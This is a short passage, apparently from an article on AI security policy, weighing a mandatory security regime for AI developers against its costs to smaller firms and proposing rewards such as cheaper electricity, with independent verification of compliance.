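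Mitch and colleagues rate the mandatory regime highest for security and compliance and worst for the burden on industry. Its costs would fall hardest on smaller developers, which have less revenue to pay for a security team, and overly strict rules could help foreign competitors. The government could limit that damage by applying the strictest tier to very few models. It could also reward compliance. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a high security level. An independent body would have to verify that level, because developers would otherwise judge their own eligibility for the rewards.
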